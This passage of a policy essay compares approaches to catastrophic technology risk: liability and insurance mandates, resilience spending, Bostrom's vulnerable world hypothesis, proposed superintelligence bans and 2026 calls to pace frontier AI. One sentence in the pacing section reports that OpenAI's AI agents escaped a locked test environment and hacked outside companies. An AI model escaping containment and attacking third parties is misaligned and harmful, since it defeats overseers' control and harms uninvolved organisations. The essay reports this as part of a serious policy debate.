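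Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* supports liability but accepts that ordinary damages don't solve the judgment-proof problem, so it proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. These would affect catastrophic risk only if courts awarded them after smaller accidents, while the company could still pay. If a laboratory's carelessness injured three people and could easily have killed a million, the award would reflect the million possible deaths. This would give companies a reason to fear near misses, but it works only if a smaller accident happens before the catastrophe. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, a kind of forecast that opponents of regulation think officials make badly.

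Liability also does little to encourage safety research that everyone can use, because a company that discovers a safer method pays for the research while its rivals share the benefit. A post for the Institute for Law & AI, whose author wants liability at the centre of AI governance, treats this as a separate problem.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance might fill some of these gaps. An insurer loses money when its customers cause harm, so it has a reason to make them careful. It can also change its terms every year without waiting for a legislature. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building.

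*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains when insurance is likely to reduce the risk to the public. Trout works with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research. A company takes less care when someone else will pay for its accidents, which economists call moral hazard. The insurer can counter this by charging careless customers more, making them pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them until they take a particular precaution. Insurance makes the public safer only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

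An insurer can't improve on a company that already takes ideal care, so Trout looks for reasons why companies take too little:

- **They can't pay for the harm.** A premium makes a judgment-proof company pay for some of it in advance.
- **Rivals copy their research.** An insurer that covers a whole industry benefits from a safety discovery whichever company uses it. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.
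- **Their founders are overconfident.** An insurer that will have to pay for a disaster has less reason to share their optimism.

Trout sees the most room for improvement in catastrophes that harm strangers. Customers may avoid a product they know is dangerous, which already gives its maker some incentive to make it safer, but strangers don't have that choice. Insurance would do little to prevent deliberate attacks, because nobody can insure against liability for harm they intend. It might make a company more careful about who uses its technology, but it wouldn't restrain the murderous individuals who worry Huemer.

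### Can insurers price a disaster?

An insurer has to judge the risk before it can reward anyone for reducing it. Trout reviews how insurers have done this for rare disasters.

| Risk | Did insurers see it coming? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Premiums in a 1981 study implied serious damage to a reactor core once in 400 reactor-years, against a government-commissioned estimate of once in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers closer to the truth. |
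| Cyberattacks of 2017 | Yes | The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. |
| COVID-19 | Life insurers did; insurers of business interruption did not | Life insurers coped fairly well. Insurers of business interruption took heavy losses. |
| September 11 attacks | No | Insurers had usually covered terrorism at no extra charge, and lost $32.5 billion. The price of a given amount of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. |

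Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they know it exists, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. Neither insurers nor governments foresaw the September 11 attacks. Where insurers did succeed, policy limits and exclusions protected them from the very largest losses, so the successes show only that they can price the part of a disaster they agree to cover, which may be small.

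Insurers are now more likely to exclude an AI disaster than to underprice it. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to the CSIS report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Trout expects any insurer willing to cover a catastrophe to charge a premium above 10% of the policy limit, or to add so many exceptions that the policy covers little. Demand is weak too, because judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy full cover.

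### Why Trout wants a mandate

Trout therefore wants a law that requires some companies to buy insurance. A poorly designed law would cover many businesses and many small harms, with coverage limits of about $100 million, and would let policies exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would comply by using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so nobody outside the company would check its judgment.

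Trout's preferred version would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer, and captives, which are owned by the company they insure, would not qualify. Trout doesn't expect the ordinary market to provide much more than $500 million of cover, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies pool the risk. The American nuclear industry has both a mutual and a pool, and the pool grew out of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

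The required cover would do little by itself to solve the judgment-proof problem. In the invented example from the previous section, a company with $20 billion in assets could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If it also had to buy $2 billion of cover at a premium that exactly matched its risk, it would raise its spending on care from $69 million to about $74 million, and the chance of disaster would fall from 1 in 400 to 1 in 440. Cover of $20 billion would raise spending to about $104 million and halve the original risk, but that is ten times the minimum Trout suggests. Most of the benefit of a $2 billion mandate would have to come from better inspection, shared research and a more realistic view of the danger.

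Insurance also depends on the courts. Comments from the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) object that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law first makes them liable for it. Trout adds that if courts judge care by what is usual in an industry, an insurer with a monopoly can save money by keeping that standard low. Trout thinks strict liability would work better.

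Trout's proposal is some way from the position that no new rules are needed. It leaves safety standards to a private body, but the state would still have to decide which companies and dangers to cover.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

Insurers have already had a chance to act as regulators of computer security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow, in the hope that insurers would discover which precautions worked and reward companies for taking them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but security hardly improved.

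Insurers had poor data because companies kept many attacks secret, and the data soon went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires instead of technical tests. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers could not tell safe customers from unsafe ones, so they based premiums on revenue and type of business, and a company that improved its security might pay no less.

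Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that competition made this worse, because an insurer that asked for a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival. Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case victims used the record in court. This reduced the insured company's liability but not the danger, and it undermines the claim that litigation uncovers the facts.

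Trout disputes part of this history, blaming the sharp rise in insurers' losses in 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. Trout notes that premiums and losses later returned to earlier levels. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected surge in ransom attacks to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic can't explain all of it. Trout also argues that insurers can require a precaution even when they can't price its effect. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Even a crude premium based on a company's size makes expansion more expensive, which may discourage companies from recklessly rushing to release products.

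Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger evidence on the main question, whether insurers rewarded better security. Trout shows that cyber insurers were profitable overall, but concedes that this is little evidence of whether they priced individual customers accurately. Trout's best counterexample is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges where it finds problems. Its ratings agree fairly well with the government regulator's. It also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, which frees it from the competition that weakened inspections in cyber insurance. But the regulator inspects the same plants, so this example can't show that an insurer would be enough on its own.

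Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. They admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Congress did not pass a broad cybersecurity reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting on insurance. Better reporting would also give insurers the data they need.

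### Spending on defences

Another approach is to accept that dangerous technology will spread, and to make society less vulnerable to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue for this approach to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as the capacity to deal with harm, including through measures taken in advance to limit the damage.

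Their argument starts from the fact that misuse is hard to recognise. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. If its developer blocks such requests, honest users suffer, and a fraudster can still split the work into innocent-looking steps. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which also work against criminals who don't use AI.

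Defenders can also use AI. Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software, so that programmers can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. If developers made their models useless for this work, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers could train their own models.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, calls a similar programme "defensive acceleration". In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He later also supported liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two.

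Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, because the methods for building AI are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to contain a dangerous ability would therefore have to restrict openly available models, then ordinary access to commercial ones, and perhaps even the publication of research. One leak or one cheaper training method could still defeat these restrictions. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

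This is an argument against restricting access, which most modest oversight does not do. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, because these would help whether or not AI proves exceptionally dangerous. They also consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention, since it could give defenders time to prepare. On these measures they agree with supporters of modest oversight and disagree with anyone who wants no new rules.

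### When attack is cheaper than defence

Spending on defences will achieve less if Huemer is right that attack will usually stay cheaper. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. A year later they acknowledged that AI might upset this balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. The internet was similarly vulnerable in its early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), better testing and faster repairs eventually improved security without restrictions on who could use a computer.

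That history is encouraging for software, where a website can recover from an attack and programmers can send a repair around the world in hours. It is a poor guide to an engineered pandemic, because deaths can't be reversed and a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. If those checks are compulsory, they are oversight at a choke point, applied to suppliers of biological materials instead of AI developers.

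Taxpayers, hospitals and everyone else who needs protection also have to pay for better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but the companies still have too little reason to reduce the danger themselves. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers governments a more selfish reason to pay. In his scenarios for the research organisation RAND, countries that cope better with AI accidents can gain a lasting competitive edge, though the scenarios are only illustrative.

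Governments have so far spent too little on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all three. It has not adopted even the transparency and auditing measures that both sides support. They propose repairing ordinary policymaking, because a government that neglects its defences will eventually resort to restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

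## The case that modest oversight is too little

Modest oversight makes a disaster less likely but doesn't rule it out, which is good enough for most dangers. Advocates of much stronger control think it is too little for a technology that a few people could use to kill millions, or for one so tempting that every government and company would take the same terrible risk with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

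### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for inventions that do good, or grey, for those that do moderate harm or a mixture of good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck, and a ball can't be put back once it is drawn because people can't un-invent things.

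Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and luckily a bomb turned out to need fissile material. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If physics research had been banned, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities were destroyed, a government might have won enough support to confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In the optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities, live without electricity and put up with informers and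 police raids, while in the pessimistic version they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated more exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

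- **Limited preventive policing.** No state can watch people closely enough to make it almost impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

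Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question and doesn't try to prove it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | How the disaster comes about | Example | What might prevent it |
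|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about | Easy nukes | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that would leave the attacker safe | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
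| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people go ahead with it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

A Type 1 vulnerability does not require a weapon that can kill everyone. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, that is 8,000 people, and civilisation could not survive 8,000 such attacks. The weapon does not have to be very easy to make, either. If five semi-skilled people could make one bulky nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a pathogen that could kill billions, a single success would be enough, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably last only a few years.

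Type 0 is the most speculative, though it has a partial precedent. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks the world was lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere.

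### Why narrower measures might fail

Bostrom considers several milder responses before he turns to surveillance. Halting all technological progress would be almost impossible, and a catastrophe in itself. He wants researchers to hold back the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. But if no adequate protection exists, this only delays the danger. Controls on materials work for uranium but would be useless if a weapon could be made from glass and batteries. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die.

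Making people less murderous would also have a limited effect. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to devastate civilisation, might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one and a million. Halving the number of willing attackers covers only about 0.3 of those six ranges, so it lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. A licensing rule that kept the technology from half of them would lower the risk by no more than that.

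Huemer has another reason for going beyond targeted restrictions. A government can restrict only what it has recognised as dangerous, and it may not foresee every way someone could try to destroy humanity. He thinks defences have the same problem. He also believes attack will stay cheaper than defence, and gives an example from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union considered building a missile defence, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would simply build more missiles, and the Soviets gave up the idea.

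If officials watched everyone, they could in principle stop an attack without having listed the weapon beforehand, but they would still have to recognise the preparations. These may look harmless on camera if no regulator has thought of the method, so Huemer's objection to targeted controls also applies to surveillance, though with less force.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers, which check them for suspicious activity. If the computers detect any, an officer looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and machines monitor the officers. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole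 world would take less than 1% of world output.

Policing within each country would not be enough. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, so a global authority would have to make it comply. The world would also need a global authority to stop states from using devastating weapons.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build any of this after a black ball appears. A blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving governments only days or hours to respond, and a monitoring system would take years to build. International agreement can take even longer. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet after decades of talks they had agreed on only limited disarmament.

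Bostrom's argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not conclude that governments should build the Panopticon. He suggests starting with partial measures such as tracking dangerous materials, checking the background of laboratory staff and protecting whistleblowers. Supporters of modest oversight want much the same things, but Bostrom expects these measures to protect against only some of the possible disasters, perhaps only for a while.

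### A ban on superintelligent AI

Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible real example of Type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a rival overtake it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the strictest conclusion from this danger. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can be sure what a system smarter than humans would want. They think building one with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they want treaties that ban companies and governments from trying.

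On a page of their website titled *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that an AI ban today would not have to intrude on ordinary people's lives, because leading AI systems still need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They accept that a consumer laptop might be enough for serious AI development in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, so they want governments to act while there are still only a few places to watch.

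This is a good answer to the fear of surveillance, at least for now. But to stop laptops from becoming powerful enough, governments would have to hold back both chips and research into algorithms for as long as the ban lasted. Algorithms are ideas, and the story of Szilard's secret suggests that ideas are hard to suppress. Even supporters of such a treaty accept that it would deprive people of some useful AI and could create openings for authoritarian rule.

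Many people besides these two writers support a ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the call, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

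### Calls to slow down in 2026

The best-known proposals of 2026 were to slow AI development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI might start improving faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

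According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. They left open when the tools should be used.

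A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be safer if they slowed down together but each would lose ground by slowing down alone. Publishing safety plans and reporting accidents would not change that. In September, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI took a similar view, writing in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the companies' rush.

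That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn what goes wrong from current models, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

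In November he followed this with an outline for legislation. The five principles in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would require or allow the following:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
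3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. **A speed limit.** A significantly more capable model could not help to build later ones until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
5. **Pacing.** The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for example by blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI has since proposed capability limits of its own.

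Risk assessments, testing and evaluators are modest oversight, as long as the state only checks the work. The power to block training is closer to licensing. The waiting period goes further, because it would forbid something the leading companies now do.

Amodei nevertheless rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he would pair the new rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also asks for regulation in addition to legal liability, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Congress has passed none of this, and *Dario Amodei Again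 Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### How much time would a speed limit buy?

People who want a ban or a pause think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the testing, the evaluators and a longer waiting period. But his group, the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. It thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

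The group's forecasting model gives a rough idea of how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

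These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, from people who already favour a longer delay. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the legal waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Even so, the waiting period would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from a much longer wait or from the fifth principle, the least definite part of his plan.

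Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a longer pause in AI progress would be a blunder if work then resumed from a worse position. He prefers pacing, but admits that nobody yet knows what it would mean in practice.

### When the watcher is the danger

Strong measures that might prevent a catastrophe could also cause one. In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Borders objects that nobody can regulate the regulators, and that nation-states "hold all the records for mass killing". He also suspects that officials helped cause COVID-19 by funding risky research, but the origin of the virus remains unsettled, so this suspicion adds little to his case.

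The historical point is much stronger, because governments have killed far more people than any individual or terrorist group has. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, not far below the 15% that counts as devastation in the hypothesis. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodians. Some people survived such governments by fleeing across a border, and foreign armies overthrew some of those governments. Under a world government that watched everyone, there would be no other country to flee to and no foreign army to intervene.

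Such a government would also have to hold on to its power, so it would have reasons to crush opponents and suppress inventions that might help them. It would need AI capable of interpreting recordings of everyone on Earth, and Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons in case a state rebelled. One authority would then control two of the technologies that people most fear. It also might not use its power to solve the problems it could solve, just as many governments still subsidise fossil fuels even though they could stop immediately.

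Ordinary mistakes would do harm too. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, and the monitors catch all of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent person in 10,000. Among 8 billion people, they would flag 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocents, or 100 innocents for each plotter. Imprisoning people at that ratio would look like tyranny before any attack, though Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept it after a few great cities had been destroyed.

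Bostrom admits much of this. He himself uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a system that its builders keep in reserve but someone else might switch on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use such a system, and adds that a careful one built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. When a reader told Huemer that the state is itself an existential risk, Huemer agreed but replied that this doesn't solve the problem of murderous individuals. Both replies are fair, but universal monitoring is worth having only if it removes more risk than it adds, and neither writer estimates either amount.

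Another reply is that new technology also brings protection, as Buterin's "defensive acceleration" assumes. If every dangerous invention has a defense, faster research in every field would shorten the time people are exposed to the danger. Controls could also slow legitimate users more than dangerous ones. If the United States banned a cheaper way of enriching uranium, companies that make reactor fuel would obey and North Korea would not. But speeding up all research also brings the dangers sooner, and vaccination campaigns and new laws take time however fast the research goes. Some weapons, perhaps including nuclear weapons, may have no defense.

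### Is the danger concentrated or spreading?

Modest oversight can work well when very few people are able to cause a catastrophe, but hardly at all when many are. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that somebody will have both the will and the means to kill millions in the coming decade. A rule that stops nine attempts out of ten cuts the chance of disaster to one in 100. Now suppose there will be fifty such people, acting separately. The same rule would let about five through, and the chance of disaster would be above 99%. The state would have to stop all but about one attempt in 5,000 to bring that chance down to one in 100. This is why people who expect dangerous abilities to spread end up discussing constant surveillance.

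Nuclear weapons still fit the first case, because fissile material is hard to make. Whether biology does depends partly on policy. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This fairly modest rule would keep the danger concentrated for longer.

AI is harder to classify. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, but American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Some developers also release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. A July 2026 letter defended this practice. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign it, though the company says it has never sought a ban. The protection that controls on the leading companies can give therefore depends on how long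 a dangerous ability takes to spread from the first company that has it to everyone else.

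## Can governments tell in advance what is dangerous?

Modest oversight applies only to a few dangerous activities, so somebody has to identify them before they do harm. People who oppose new rules doubt that officials can do this. Huemer doubts it too, which is partly why he considers surveillance of everyone.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described what is known as the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments could still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to do so well. Its makers are still changing it, and many of its effects appear only after people have built businesses and habits around it. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that governments struggle to restrict it.

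The car followed this pattern. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson points out that manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments began to clean them up. He also describes a variation on the dilemma, from a 1993 paper on fisheries by Donald Ludwig and colleagues. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and political pressure leads officials to allow a bigger catch when in doubt. This can lead to overfishing even where the law is meant to prevent it.

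If the dilemma were absolute, regulation would always come too early or too late. Parson thinks experience refutes this version, since industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe. He explains the differences between technologies using two separate conditions, knowledge (understanding what could go wrong and what would prevent it) and control (having the technical, legal and political ability to act). Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

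| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed fairly well** | | | |
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Good | Slow at first, but it catches up | Exhaust fumes, factory waste |
| Complex systems with precautions built in | Weak, because disasters are rare and complicated | Strong | Nuclear power, airlines |
| Extreme risks from research itself | Very weak, because experts disagree about whether the danger exists | Very strong | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders |
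| **Hard to manage** | | | |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | Arrives after the product is in wide use | Weak, because an established industry resists | Smog, chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak until people have used the technology for some time | Weak, because rules have to reach many users | Smartphones, climate engineering |
| Weakly defined technologies | Weak, because one name covers many different things | Weak, because rules are easy to aim badly or evade | AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology |

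### Where nuclear power, pathogens and AI fit

Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma at its worst, but Parson counts it among the successes. Engineers can't work out every way a reactor might fail, and serious accidents are too rare to teach most operators much. But there are few plants, competent organisations run them, and almost everybody agrees that they need strict control. Operators can therefore add several layers of protection without knowing which will matter. Parson doesn't extend this verdict to radioactive waste disposal or the risk that someone will divert nuclear material to make weapons.

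Governments know even less in advance about the dangers of pathogen research. When virologists tried to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, experts disagreed about whether a catastrophe was a real possibility, and they had no good way to settle the question. Governments still had strong control because they pay for much of this research, and the US government suspended funding for some of the experiments while it assessed the risk. This kind of control weakens as the tools become cheaper. Parson mentions gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200, though their abilities were limited at the time. He thinks the only options for dealing with powerful, widespread tools of this kind are for governments to intervene earlier, during the research, or to hope for the best.

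Parson lists AI among the weakly defined technologies, his hardest category. The name covers spam filters, drug-discovery tools and chatbots, so people debating "AI" can easily be thinking of different things. A rule for all of it would probably restrict a lot of harmless work and still miss some of the danger.

Frontier AI models fit this category less well than AI in general does. Because few developers build them, governments have some of the control they have over nuclear plants. But finished models are easy to copy, and there is no general agreement that AI needs strict control. Governments also know less in advance about how dangerous a model is, because the harm it does depends partly on what its users try to do with it.

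Parson advises governments to act earlier, with less knowledge, and to write rules that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn. He would give technical experts more authority, including some power to decide what the rules cover, and he accepts that this would take some decisions away from elected politicians. Adjustable rules suit modest oversight, but Parson would sometimes go further and restrict research that seems likely to produce dangerous abilities that nobody could later control.

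### Dangers that scientists saw early

Scientists have sometimes recognised a danger years before anyone could have caused it. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and within months physicists in several countries realised that this might lead to a bomb. Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep their results secret, but a French team published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" might follow.

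The warning was correct, and it came six years before the first bomb. But the physicists feared that Germany would build the weapon first, and their letter helped start the American effort to build it rather than leading to restraint. Experts had not always been so perceptive. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine".

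In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. Some of them feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could continue with safeguards matched to the risk. The US government issued guidelines the next year and relaxed them as experience accumulated.

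The feared disasters never happened, and the techniques became the basis of a large and useful industry. Asilomar therefore looks like a fairly harmless false alarm, though the lack of a disaster doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary. Parson admits that the research cases he counts as successes, including Asilomar, might instead be gambles that turned out well. The same problem affects any judgment about a rare catastrophe. For example, if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been about a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

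In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists gave an even earlier warning, in the journal *Science*, about "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. Scientists might one day build bacteria from the opposite forms. The group feared that such bacteria could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread widely. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and recommended that nobody make them unless new evidence showed they would be safe. Some members of the group had themselves been working towards mirror cells.

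Early control should be easiest in a case like this, because no business or patient depends on mirror bacteria. The main drawback is losing any benefits they might have had. But nobody can fully test the warning without creating mirror bacteria.

Researchers, not officials, gave all three warnings. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that biologists have also taken the lead in regulating gene editing since Asilomar. A government that wants early warnings therefore needs researchers willing to speak up and officials who can tell when to believe them.

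### Dangers that people missed or ignored

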